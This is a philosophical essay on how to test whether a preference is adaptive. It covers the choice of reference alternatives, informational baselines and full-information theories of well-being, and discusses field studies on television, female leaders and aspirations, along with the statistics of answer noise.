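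The distinction explains why the activist's preference seems sound, since he too learned what collective work was like by doing it. But attention is not always a safeguard. The hostages in the Stockholm bank could attend to little except their captors, and this may be how they came to side with them. Pettigrew could answer that fear for their lives made it hard for the hostages to make up their own minds.

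The requirement of access to other ways of thinking is harder to apply without a reference set. The patient may have heard a dozen theories about which kinds of work are most productive, but never the view that an unproductive life is worth living. To judge that this missing view mattered more than the theories he had heard, the tester has to think it deserved his consideration. A tester who shared the patient's view of work might think the patient had heard everything relevant.

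### Does injustice depend on the preferences it explains?

Pettigrew also worries that Enoch's account may be circular. Whether a society is oppressive seems to depend in part on whether its members get what they want, leaving aside any wants that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's criterion, we need to know whether the society is oppressive before we can say which adaptive wants are bad.

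Pettigrew imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others and those open to men reward the pursuit of their own interests. Women grow up fairly altruistic and men fairly self-centred, though neither to an extreme. Everyone's preferences fit the roles open to them, so everyone is satisfied. If nothing is wrong with these preferences, we would hesitate to call the society oppressive. But whether something is wrong with them depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that this question may have no answer, rather than one we might fail to discover.

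Enoch already says that we must not define the injustice as the damage to autonomy it is supposed to explain, because that would be circular. He can point to a wrong that does not depend on what the women want. For example, a law that bars them from every role except caring treats them unfairly even if they are delighted with it. The case is harder when no law or penalty keeps anyone out of other roles and only upbringing steers girls towards care. Enoch then needs a view about what parents and schools owe children. Such a view would break the circle, but two testers with different ideas about education could reach opposite verdicts on the same childhood.

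### Is adaptation what is wrong?

Some philosophers think the search for a bad process is mistaken. They argue that if adaptive preferences are a problem, it cannot be because they are adaptive. If the hungry woman's preference is bad because it ruins her health, it would be just as bad in someone who had formed it with every option open to her. If it is bad because society wronged her, a preference produced by pure indoctrination, with no change in her options, could be bad for the same reason. If it rests on a false belief, the problem is that the belief is false. Once we have identified these faults, calling the preference adaptive seems to add nothing to the explanation. The preference of the teenager who happily turned to philosophy is also adaptive, but it has none of these faults.

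The best reply is that adapting is odd in itself. Enoch distinguishes reasons that concern the thing a person wants from reasons that concern the state of wanting it. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money gives you a reason to have the belief but no evidence that it is true. Likewise, the teenager might be happier if she stopped preferring music, but this does not make a life in music any less desirable. If she changes her ranking to be happier, she does so for the wrong kind of reason. The fault would be there even if she were better off and nobody had wronged her.

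*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* offers another candidate, a peculiar error in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. For example, a man who misses a promotion might still say that he cares most about success, but start using "success" to mean a quiet life. He would seem to have kept his old standard while applying a new one.

These replies explain why adapting may involve a flaw in reasoning, but they do less to show why anyone else should discount the resulting preference. Enoch himself says that adapting can be an excellent idea, and even a means of survival for people under oppression. He also denies that a preference is less a person's own merely because she formed it for the wrong kind of reason.

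An official has a more practical reason to care about adaptation, because she may be treating a preference as evidence of what suits someone. Suppose Jayamma would have grown fond of any job she had. Her fondness for carrying bricks would then be no evidence of whether carrying suits her better than moulding, even if carrying did her no harm and nobody had wronged her. Adaptation explains this loss of evidence, but to detect it the official has to choose another job and ask what Jayamma would have preferred if she had held that one.

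### Letting a discussion choose the alternatives

Sen avoids choosing the alternatives himself. In a passage quoted in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016), he explains that he objects to "one predetermined canonical list" that a theorist has chosen without public discussion, not to listing capabilities in general. Such a list would prevent the public from usefully helping to decide what to include and why. A tester who follows Sen would take the reference set from public reasoning and expect people to revise it.

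Jansson separates two kinds of deliberation in Sen's work. One takes place through elections, a free press and public debate. The other consists of more personal dialogues, in which people examine their own values with the help of others. Sen thinks that voting conveys rather little information without the discussion that may go with it. He also thinks that just institutions do not prevent all injustice, since people can bully and oppress one another even under good laws.

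Sen explains the need for dialogue with an analogy. The sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth, so someone who did not know their distances might conclude that they are the same size. People's views of society also depend on their position in it. A woman who lives where girls may not go to school might see little value in education, perhaps because this makes her situation easier to bear. Hearing from people in other positions gives her facts and ideas she could not have considered before. Sen doubts that anyone can become completely impartial, but he thinks people can become more impartial.

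Jansson observes that he says very little about who should deliberate, where, or on whose initiative. These details can change the reference set. For example, three women from a village might meet to decide which alternatives a tester should use. All three propose the town job with childcare, two add a tailoring workshop, and one adds a large annuity. They could include only what all three propose, what most of them propose, or everything proposed.

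| Rule for including an alternative | Alternatives added to the reference set |
|---|---|
| Everyone proposes it | Town job |
| At least two propose it | Town job, workshop |
| Anyone proposes it | Town job, workshop, annuity |

A neighbour might prefer working at home to the town job, but prefer the workshop to working at home. If her ranking stays fixed, her preference for working at home passes the choice version of the test under the strictest rule for including alternatives and fails under the other two. All three rules seem fair enough, and the verdict can change even if nobody in the group is biased.

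Robeyns, who also favours a procedure over a fixed list, proposes that anyone selecting capabilities should state the list openly, defend it, and justify the method used to draw it up. The list should be as detailed as its purpose requires and leave out nothing important. If it is meant for policy, they should first draw up an ideal version without considering data or political feasibility, then a practical one. This last rule is useful here because experts can adapt too. Officials who begin with the surveys they already have may forget to ask about anything the surveys omit. Robeyns's criteria make such omissions easier to notice, but two groups could follow them all and still settle on different alternatives.

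### Does a fair discussion presuppose the value of autonomy?

Jansson argues that Sen's procedure is less neutral than Sen supposes. Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about its value, so the capabilities people need to take part must be valuable too, whatever the participants later decide. Since the dialogues are supposed to help people choose their values for themselves, Sen also relies on the perfectionist idea that personal autonomy is good for everyone, although he rejects perfectionism.

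Sen might reply that he means autonomy only in a formal sense, in which people are autonomous if they want to have the desires they act on, whatever those desires are for. Jansson does not think this helps, because even the formal notion favours people who are independent and examine themselves critically. It also gives Sen no way to deal with someone who has adapted so thoroughly that she wholeheartedly wants what she was taught to want. Since Sen is concerned about such people, he seems to need a notion that also takes account of the conditions in which they formed their desires.

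Jansson thinks a procedure built on autonomy excludes other ways of deciding what to value, such as following tradition, a religious text or one's grandmother. This seems slightly too strong. A woman might think carefully about her grandmother's advice, conclude that it has always been right, and decide to keep following it, in which case her preference would have survived reflection. Sen's procedure allows deference to authority, but it counts against someone who defers and refuses to discuss why.

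One can also defend public discussion without claiming that a reflective life is better for the participants. A court hears witnesses to find out what happened, not to improve their characters. Similarly, a council might consult people about jobs because they know things that officials do not. This defence suits public debate better than Sen's personal dialogues, in which people are supposed to scrutinise themselves. It does not answer all of Jansson's argument, however, since participants must still be able to understand the proposals, find the time to attend and speak without fear. The organisers must secure these conditions before the discussion begins, and cannot leave them for the participants to vote on. Jansson thinks that Sen could admit to some perfectionism without making his approach less appealing.

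### When the participants have adapted

If people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances, the proposals they make in a discussion may have adapted too. Sen answers that discussion itself is the remedy, because participants learn how things look to others. This is plausible when those others take part. Suppose an official holds a meeting at Jayamma's kiln to find out what the women would like to do. If only the women who carry bricks attend, they may ask for softer pads and some shade. If the official also invites women from a kiln where women mould bricks, someone is likely to mention moulding. The choice of whom to invite therefore largely determines which alternatives are considered, as the choice of reference set did for a single tester.

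Inviting more people does not always solve the problem. The women may keep quiet if their employers or husbands are present. Jansson also reports the worry that a majority may legitimately suppress what a minority values, and that a procedure with no content of its own does not protect against this. If most people at a meeting think that girls need no schooling, a vote would only record that view.

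Tania Burchardt and Polly Vizard dealt with this difficulty when they developed a list of capabilities for monitoring equality in Britain. They drew a core list from international human rights agreements, then refined and extended it through discussions with members of the public, including people from groups at high risk of discrimination. Starting from human rights kept the list from depending entirely on what participants had learned to expect, and the discussions added concerns the agreements had not spelled out. But that protection comes from the core list, which the participants did not write. The list is also better suited to comparing groups across a country than to testing one woman's preference because, like Nussbaum's list, it does not pick out a particular job or school.

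A meeting could also protect itself by letting any participant add an alternative without the others' consent. One woman who still wants to mould bricks could then put moulding in the reference set, even if all her neighbours had given up on it. But the same rule would also let someone add the annuity, and almost everyone at the kiln would then fail the choice version of the test.

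## What should the person be supposed to know?

Once a meeting or an official has settled the alternatives, the tester still has to decide what to assume the person knows about them. This decision matters a lot in the case of the woman who works unpaid at home. Suppose the reference set contains only home, field labour and the plain town job, without childcare or transport. In the earlier example, her ratings depended only on whether an option was available and whether she knew the long-run pay. Here they also depend on other things she might find out.

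### From hearing of a job to having done it

In the baseline with the least information, she knows only that the town job exists and that she could have it. A tester can set fuller baselines by adding, one after another, the consequences of taking the job, the opinions of women who do it, a year's experience of doing it herself, and all other relevant facts.

| Baseline | What she learns | Rating of home | Rating of town job | Her preference for home |
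|---|---|---|---|---|
| The option exists | The firm would hire her | 6 | 5 | Pass |
| Its consequences | The pay rises every year | 6 | 7 | Fail |
| Reports from workers | The foreman is harsh and the walk home is frightening | 6 | 5 | Pass |
| A year in the job | She makes friends and enjoys having her own money | 5 | 8 | Fail |
| Full information | Everything relevant | ? | ? | ? |

Her rating of field labour never rises above 4, so it does not affect the verdict. She rated the town job at 3 while it was out of reach, so whenever she now prefers it to home, her ranking has reversed. The choice and ranking versions therefore agree in every row where she has ratings.

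A tester who wanted a particular verdict could stop at the row that gave it, and could defend that choice. Pay is easy to write down and check, but knowing it gives her little idea of what the days are like. The workers can tell her that, but the women who disliked the job most have probably left, so the tester should look for some of them too. She would learn things from doing the job herself that she couldn't learn from any report, but "having done it" could mean several baselines, depending on how long she had worked there. After a week she might have rated the job at 4, because she had met the foreman but not yet made any friends.

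### When moral facts count as information

Khader has stated her counterfactual condition in more than one way. In 2012 she wrote that a preference may be causally related to oppression if the person would lose it after more exposure to better conditions or to "the (moral or nonmoral) facts". The words in brackets make a large difference because they include moral facts in what the person is supposed to know.

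A tester who supposes that the person knows the moral facts must first decide what those facts are, because nobody can know something false. Suppose the woman stays at home partly because she believes that a good wife does not earn her own living. One tester thinks that this is false and that wives have as much right to work as husbands. He supposes that she knows this, along with everything the workers told her, and predicts that she would take the job. A second tester shares her view of wives, so he supposes only that she knows the same facts about the pay, the foreman and the walk, and predicts that she would stay at home. The testers could not settle this disagreement by visiting the firm.

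Khader can accept this, since her theory openly relies on an idea of flourishing. But she already uses that idea to help decide which preferences are harmful enough to investigate. If the baseline also contains moral facts, the tester's moral views affect the verdict twice, and the counterfactual is a poor check on those views.

Her word "exposure" can be read more weakly, to mean that the woman hears the case for equality, perhaps from a neighbour who has acted on it, and makes up her own mind. The woman would then learn that some people hold this view and why. A tester could include this information in the baseline even if they thought the view was wrong. They would also have to accept that the woman might listen carefully and still disagree, however sure they were that the view was right.

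### Brandt and Railton

A tester who distrusts any limit on what the person is supposed to know could set no limit, as full-information accounts of well-being do. These accounts hold, roughly, that what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example of the problem they address. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her.

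The philosopher Richard Brandt held that something is good if a person would desire it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which involves no therapist. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as a process in which the person draws on logic, the science of the day and publicly available evidence, and pictures the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A fact is relevant if it would affect particular desires, which seems to exclude news so depressing that the person would stop wanting anything.

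Restricting the information to the science of the day makes Brandt's procedure possible for people to carry out, but the procedure can then miss harms that nobody knows about yet. A worker in 1900 might have liked a job that exposed him to dust, decades before doctors discovered that the dust was deadly. Brandt's procedure would not have changed his mind, even though the job was bad for him. Loeb (1995) objected that such a restriction makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives.

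Brandt also worried that his procedure might classify almost all learned likings as irrational, including people's liking for Christmas carols and their own mothers, since repeating the facts about how someone acquired a liking could conceivably weaken it. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that the procedure would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* rejects this answer because "would actually" still makes a counterfactual claim. That seems hasty, because what would happen is different from what conceivably could. A cup could break when someone puts it down on a table, but it usually would not. In practice, though, a tester rarely knows which desires would survive the procedure.

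*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the chapter on Brandt in that book, makes the stronger criticism that his procedure, which he called value-free, favours analysis over emotion and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. The chapter accepts these values as necessary for rational dialogue. But the values still matter to a tester, because a woman who loves her home without having examined why might lose some of that love by examining it repeatedly.

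Peter Railton, another defender of full information, held, according to Loeb, that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. The informed person acts as an adviser to her actual self. This avoids a problem with asking what she would want for herself once informed. A woman who knew everything might want to spend her evenings on advanced mathematics, which would be useless to her actual self if she could not follow it. The adviser instead considers what she would want for the woman as she actually is. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls theories of this kind Ideal Advisor accounts.

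### Can anyone take in all the facts?

Velleman objected that a person must learn the facts in some form, and that the form affects what she wants. The woman could learn about the walk home from a police statistic showing that attacks are rare, or from a neighbour who describes being followed by a man one night. Both might be accurate and vivid. If she hears the neighbour's story first, she may hardly listen when told about the pay. Brandt's instruction to be vivid does not determine which form or order to use. A tester could require the preference to stay the same under every reasonable presentation, but would then have to decide which presentations are reasonable.

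Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable". The forum post *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reconstructs his argument. An adviser who only reads about a life misses whatever can be learned only through experience. If she lives the possible lives one after another, her memories of earlier ones affect how she experiences later ones. A woman who remembers ten years in town cannot find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she might have judged the same life differently at different times, and someone has to decide which judgement counts.

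Gwern replies that this objection works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. No moral theory could meet that standard, since we can invent cases that defeat any decision method. Gwern also describes a reply by Stephen Campbell, who would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and use points to break ties. The result would be rough, but people already make rough comparisons, such as those between flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa, whom Gwern also discusses, doubts that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it, because knowing what something is like may not tell her how good it is.

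Campbell's reply is useful to a tester, who usually has to compare home with only one or two jobs, not every possible life. The ice cream example is less helpful. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts choosing a life with choosing ice cream. Someone's tastes will be the same whether she eats liquorice ice cream or peach. But someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. Rosati argues that an adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

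Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Beaulieu also defends full information in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. By Gwern's account, Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let the adviser appreciate very different points of view. Actors and novelists do something like this on a small scale. But a novelist who can imagine both a nun and a gambler usually writes as neither, and her preference between their lives comes from her own life, which differs from both.

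Rosati's other objection would apply even if such an adviser were possible. A person's good must connect with what she cares about, but an adviser may have to acquire feelings that the person lacks. Someone without empathy might ignore an empathetic adviser, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the chocolate pie that an imaginary chocolate lover would choose. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to her own.

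Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are already part of what motivates people. A blunt man who wishes he were kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder version of himself. This reply works well for him, but it is weaker for people who have adapted thoroughly, and they are the people the test was meant to help. If the woman at home has given up every thought of earning her own money, she may have no ideal of independence, and so no reason to listen to an adviser who recommends the town job.

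### Stopping short of full information

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations that full-information accounts remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People care about an evening at home partly because they have few evenings. Someone who remembered thousands of lives might care less about any one of them. Murphy notes that a theory that requires less information might avoid the objections.

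Norlin suggests a baseline on which the person knows everything she is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept it, since she speaks of people judging in ordinary good conditions, free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. But this baseline has a serious weakness when used to test for adaptive preferences. A woman whose family kept her out of school may now be capable of understanding less about a job than her brother is. If the tester accepts that limit, her deprivation makes the test less likely to identify her preference as adaptive. If the tester imagines her with the schooling she missed, he changes her past as well as her information.

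Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues from within Railton's theory that the adviser cannot want the woman to want something that it would be irrational for her to want. Whether a desire is rational for her depends on how she could rationally acquire it, so the advice depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her. Suppose the adviser remembers the friendships in the town job, and knows only from those memories that the woman would love it. The adviser can report the friendships, but the woman may reasonably doubt the report. The information used as the baseline is then much closer to what she could learn by hearing from workers than to what she would know from having lived several lives.

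A commenter on Gwern's post proposes accepting some disagreement between equally well-informed versions of a person. If they recommend different lives, perhaps none of those lives is better for her than the others. The tester would then write "no verdict" in the last row of the table. This seems more honest than inventing two numbers, but an official with one place on a training course still has to decide who to offer it to.

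### Experiences that change the judge

A year in the town job may also change what the woman cares about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without it and changes her central preferences. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* describes the usual way of making decisions, which Paul criticises. A person imagines what the new experience would be like and how much she would value it, does the same for her present life, and chooses the better of the two. If she can learn what the new experience is like only by having it, she cannot imagine it beforehand.

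Terlazzo relies on such experiences to argue that an adaptive preference may be bad for a person from only some standpoints in her life. Suppose that at eighteen the woman could have gone to work in town or married into a household where wives stay at home. Either life would have changed her. She married and, over twenty years, came to love running the household. At forty, staying there may be better for the person she has become than taking the town job. But the eighteen-year-old might have been better off becoming someone who loved working in town. From that earlier standpoint, her present preference is bad for her because it took the place of a better one. Terlazzo thinks both claims hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

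This makes lived experience an awkward baseline. The 8 in the table may mean that the woman has discovered how well the job suits her, or that a year in the job has made her into someone it suits. A year in a pleasant convent might likewise have made her into someone suited to convent life. The tester could try to give her the memories of the year without changing her values. That might work for the walk home, since she could learn that the road is safe without becoming a different person. It is less promising for the friendships, because someone who remembers the friends without caring about them does not know what having those friendships was like.

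The tester can check whether it matters that a year in the job would change her. If she would take the job before the year and be glad of it afterwards, her preference for home fails from both standpoints. In the harder case, shown in the table, she would turn the job down after hearing from the workers but would keep it after a year in it. A tester who treats the later judgement as the true one merely because it comes with more experience ignores the possibility that twenty more years at home would have made her an equally experienced judge with the opposite opinion.

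The right standpoint may depend partly on the purpose of the test. An official planning courses for eighteen-year-olds has good reason to consider who they could become, since both changes are still open to them. When he decides what to offer the forty-year-old, the life she has already built should count for more. He could still offer her the job, but he should not assume that her affection for her household is a mistake that a year elsewhere would correct.

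### What has adapted?

Information tests some states of mind better than others. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing the word "preferences" with four terms: beliefs, choices, desires and values. It argues that separating them can prevent inappropriate intervention. The woman's reason for staying at home could involve any of the four, and each calls for a different addition to the test.

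| What has adapted | Her situation | What the tester should add |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She wants the job but has nobody to look after the children | The missing option |
| Belief | She wrongly thinks that the firm will not hire married women | Information |
| Desire | She knows she could once have wanted the job, but no longer does | The option, and perhaps a chance to try it |
| Value | She thinks that a good wife does not earn her own living | A chance to hear and answer other views |

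A leaflet about wages won't help a woman who already knows what a job pays but has no childcare. If she takes the job as soon as a nursery opens, her choice had adapted to her circumstances, but her wants may have been the same throughout. Vasanti, by contrast, falsely believed she would end up on the street if she left her violent husband. Learning that her birth family would take her back could have corrected that belief.

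Offering an option often also supplies information. If the firm offers the woman a job, she learns that it hires married women. As with the pay in the earlier example, the tester should tell her this before making the offer. If the news alone makes her want the job, her belief that the firm didn't hire married women was probably the cause of her indifference. If she wants the job only once it is offered, her desire had probably adapted to the job being unavailable. Trying the job could also revive the desire, but it could instead create a new one, which brings back the problem of transformation.

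Values are the hardest to test because neither a nursery nor a wage table bears directly on whether wives should earn. To add a moral claim to the baseline, the tester must decide that it is true, and a year in town may change her values without showing that the old ones were mistaken. Changing her values may also harm her more than correcting a belief would. She can learn the firm's hiring policy in an afternoon, but if she abandons her view of a good wife, she may quarrel with her sisters and lose the respect of people she depends on.

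### Doing without idealisation

All the thicker baselines idealise the person by replacing her actual attitudes with those she would have in some improved condition. Enoch, in an earlier article quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should do this. We check a watch's batteries because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Likewise, if a woman's wants determine what is good for her, it is unclear why we should improve them first.

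Sobel's 2009 article suggests an answer with an example. Someone may have no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, although he would love it if he did. His indifference is hardly a response to pineapple, since he does not know what it is like. Knowing this would let him form an attitude to pineapple itself. This seems a good reason to tell the woman about the pay and the walk, but it is a weaker reason to give her a new character before she judges them.

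Many subjectivists, who think that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, have used adaptive preferences as a reason to idealise those attitudes, because oppressed people seem worse off than their satisfied wants suggest. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace adapted attitudes by appealing to autonomy or any other ideal condition. He also argues that subjectivism without idealisation can explain why the well-being of oppressed people should not be limited to satisfying their adapted attitudes. Murphy also defends a theory of well-being based on actual desires.

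The woman at home already has many wants besides her preference for staying there. She may want to sleep through the night, to stop asking her husband for money and to pay her daughter's school fees. The town job could satisfy all three even if she does not want the job. An official who relied on these wants would not need to imagine what she would think after a year in town, or to tell her that her preference for home is not really hers. But he would have to weigh them against that preference, and she might say that staying at home matters more to her than all the rest.

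If she has adapted so completely that she wants nothing her present life does not provide, her current wants give the official no reason to offer her anything. A subjectivist could then say that in another life she would have had more wants and satisfied more of them. This still relies on the attitudes she would actually have in each life, not those of an informed adviser. But someone has to choose which other life to compare with hers, and the result may depend on whether that life is spent in the town job or in a relative's house.

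## What happens when people really get new options or information?

Nobody can compare the woman's life at home with her life in the town job, because she will live only one of them. If she takes the job, a tester can ask what she thinks after a year, but not what she would have thought by then if she had stayed at home. Testers therefore estimate the missing answer from other people whose options or information really did change.

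Testers have to decide which other people to compare the woman with. Her sister grew up in the same house but stayed at school longer. Women in the next district may have had the same schooling but belong to a different religion. If these people reacted differently from one another to a new job, the verdict will depend on whom the tester chooses, just as it depends on the choice of alternatives.

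### Cable television in Indian villages

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, treated the spread of cable television in India as a natural experiment. They used a survey of 2,700 households, each with a member aged fifty or over, in 180 villages. Interviewers visited every year for three years, and 21 of the villages got cable for the first time during the second or third year. Jensen and Oster compared changes in women's answers in those villages with changes elsewhere. Because they followed the same women, lasting differences between villages, such as some having always been more conservative, could not produce the result.

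The interviewers asked whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, for example if she neglects the children or cooks badly. After cable arrived, women accepted beating in about 0.16 fewer situations on average, equivalent to one woman in six accepting it in one fewer situation. They also became eight percentage points more likely to have a say in major household purchases, and fewer of them wanted their next child to be a boy.

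Cable mainly gave the women information about other ways of life. It did not bring them a job or a place to go if their husbands beat them. Broadcasters chose what to show, and the survey did not record which programmes the women watched. Some might have watched a serial about a woman lawyer, and others a serial about an obedient daughter-in-law. So even if cable changed their attitudes, a tester could not specify the informational baseline that had this effect.

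Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the original data and code, but found a problem with one of the six questions. Jensen and Oster had said it was about a wife whose family fails to give the expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who takes household money and misuses it or spends it on herself. In the state of Tamil Nadu, about 80 per cent of women accepted beating in that situation, whereas only 3.1 per cent had accepted it in a national survey that asked about the family's gifts. Without this question, the drop shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11 situations and the statistical evidence for it becomes weak. The share of women who rejected beating in all six situations hardly changed.

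The drop was 0.32 situations among women with some schooling, but only about 0.06, effectively zero, among women with none, who made up 53.8 per cent of the sample. A tester predicting how cable would affect a woman who never went to school would therefore expect her attitude to soften a little if they used the average for all women, but to stay the same if they used the average for women without schooling. The second group seems the better choice, but the tester could also match her age, caste and income. Each narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer women, so the estimate becomes less reliable.

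The small effect on women without schooling does not show that their attitudes were settled, because many of them may have missed the new information. In villages with cable, only 38 per cent of the women who had neither schooling nor a television at home watched at least once a week.

The reanalysis has its own critics. In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, the economist Berk Özler accused Iversen and Palmer-Jones of "data mining" in an earlier report, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*. He complained that they had run 54 tests on subgroups without correcting for the number of tests. He also quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways to construct the index of attitudes to beating made the result statistically insignificant.

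Özler's complaint is fair for the long list of subgroups, but weaker against the finding about education, because Jensen and Oster had already found larger effects among better-educated women in a 2007 working paper. But Iversen and Palmer-Jones also showed by simulation that a survey in which only 21 villages got cable would probably miss effects of this size. A statistically significant result from such a small study is more likely to be a fluke. The cable study therefore provides modest evidence that educated women's attitudes changed, and little evidence about everyone else's.

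### Village leaders and documentary films

A 1993 Indian law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this to study the effect of female leaders in West Bengal. They collected 8,453 surveys from adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. Because the selection was random, the villages with female leaders should have been much like the others beforehand.

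Parents and adolescents both had higher aspirations for boys than for girls. In villages where a woman had led the council for two election cycles, this gap was 32 per cent smaller among adolescents and 20 per cent smaller among parents than in villages where the post had never been reserved for a woman. In the villages led by women, the gap between boys' and girls' educational attainment had also disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework.

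The legislature had chosen political office as the alternative girls would see, and voters had chosen the particular woman. Beaman and her co-authors found no change in young women's job opportunities, so they concluded that the leaders had mainly served as role models. If so, the girls' awareness had changed more than their options. But job opportunities are only one kind of option. A council leader might also repair the road to the school or put a well closer to the houses, which would give girls who fetch water more time to study.

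About two thirds of the gap between adolescent boys and girls remained. A tester could take this as a sign that boys and girls really do want somewhat different things, or as adaptation that a single female leader was not enough to undo. The study gives no reason to prefer either reading, because it only compares villages that had a female leader with villages that did not. It doesn't show what girls would want in a village where women had always led.

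Averages also do not show how individuals changed. Suppose that 40 of 100 girls want a career before a woman leads the council, and 50 want one afterwards. This could be because ten girls began to want a career and nobody else changed, or because thirty began to want one and twenty others stopped after seeing how the leader's neighbours treated her. The ranking version of the counterfactual test concerns whether a particular person's ranking would reverse, and the average does not identify the girls whose rankings did.

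An experiment in rural Ethiopia separated the effect of awareness from that of new options more clearly. In *The Future in Mind*, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014) invited randomly chosen people to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or business without help from the government or charities. A placebo group watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, and a control group only answered the survey. Six months later, aspirations had risen in the documentary group but not in the other two. The placebo group matters because an outing to see any film might cheer people up. The documentaries gave nobody land, credit or training, so the rise in aspirations can hardly be a response to new options.

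The film-makers may have led some viewers to seriously consider an option they already had. CSAE's *The Future in Mind* (2014), a post about the same project by the Oxford research centre, explains that everyone dismisses some possible futures and fails even to imagine others. Aspirations then direct attention to some options and away from the rest. A farmer who had never considered opening a shop might begin to consider it after watching a man like himself open one.

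The choice of films matters here as much as the choice of alternatives does in a thought experiment. All the documentaries were about people who had succeeded. If most people who open a shop in such a village lose their savings, a farmer who has seen only the successes is more ambitious but not better informed. To find out what he would prefer with accurate information, a tester would need to show him failures too, roughly in proportion to how often they occur. The researchers were instead testing whether low aspirations keep poor people from making investments that would pay off.

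### How often answers change for no clear reason

When someone changes her answer after getting a new option, the tester needs to know how often people change their answers without one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, using decisions about kidney transplants. They repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as how many children depended on the patient and how many years of life the transplant would add. Everyone took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not remember their earlier answers.

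Depending on the comparison, about 6 to 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual answer. People were more consistent when seven of the eight features favoured one patient than when four favoured each. They received no new facts about these patients between sessions.

Some of the changes may still have had good reasons. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers cannot tell which from the choices alone. The rate might also be different for decisions about people's own lives, which they have usually thought about for longer. On the other hand, ordinary survey respondents may be less consistent than these 404 participants, who were the ones out of 1,410 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

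To see how much these slips matter, suppose a firm offers the town job to 1,000 women who work at home. The offer leads 100 of them to switch from preferring home to preferring the job. The other 900 prefer the same option throughout, whether home or the job. A tester asks each woman for her preference once before the offer and once after it, and each answer has a 10 per cent chance of misstating her preference.

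1. Among the 100 women whose ranking reversed, the chance of answering "home" and then "job" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 81 of them do so.
2. A woman with a steady ranking gives this pair of answers only if she slips exactly once. If she prefers home, she must slip after the offer, and if she prefers the job, she must slip before it. In either case the chance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so 81 of the 900 do so.
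3. In total, 162 women change their answer from "home" to "job", and only half of them have changed their ranking.

So a woman who changes her answer in this way is as likely to have slipped as to have had an adaptive preference. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *e* is the chance of a slip, then

> odds of a reversal after the changed answer = odds before it × (1 − *e*) / *e*.

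The table gives the probability that a woman's ranking reversed, once she has changed her answer from "home" to "job".

| Chance of a slip | If 10% of such women reverse | If 30% of such women reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 50% | 79% |
| 20% | 31% | 63% |

The tester can do much better by asking more often. Suppose that slips happen 10 per cent of the time, that 100 of 1,000 such women reverse, and that the tester asks each woman twice before the offer and twice after it. About 66 of the 100 women who reversed will say "home" both times and then "job" both times, compared with about 7 of the other 900. A woman who gives these four answers therefore has a 90 per cent chance of having reversed. This assumes that slips are independent. If a woman repeats an answer because she remembers giving it before, asking again adds little.

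Testers who repeat their questions still need a comparison group. The figure of 10 or 30 per cent would most obviously come from how many other women reversed their preference after such an offer. If 10 per cent of women without schooling reversed and 30 per cent of women from farming families did, the tester could assign either figure to a woman who belongs to both groups. A control group is also useful because something else may have happened between the interviews. If a flood ruined the harvest, women might come to prefer paid work whether or not anyone had offered them a job.

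### Patients and the public

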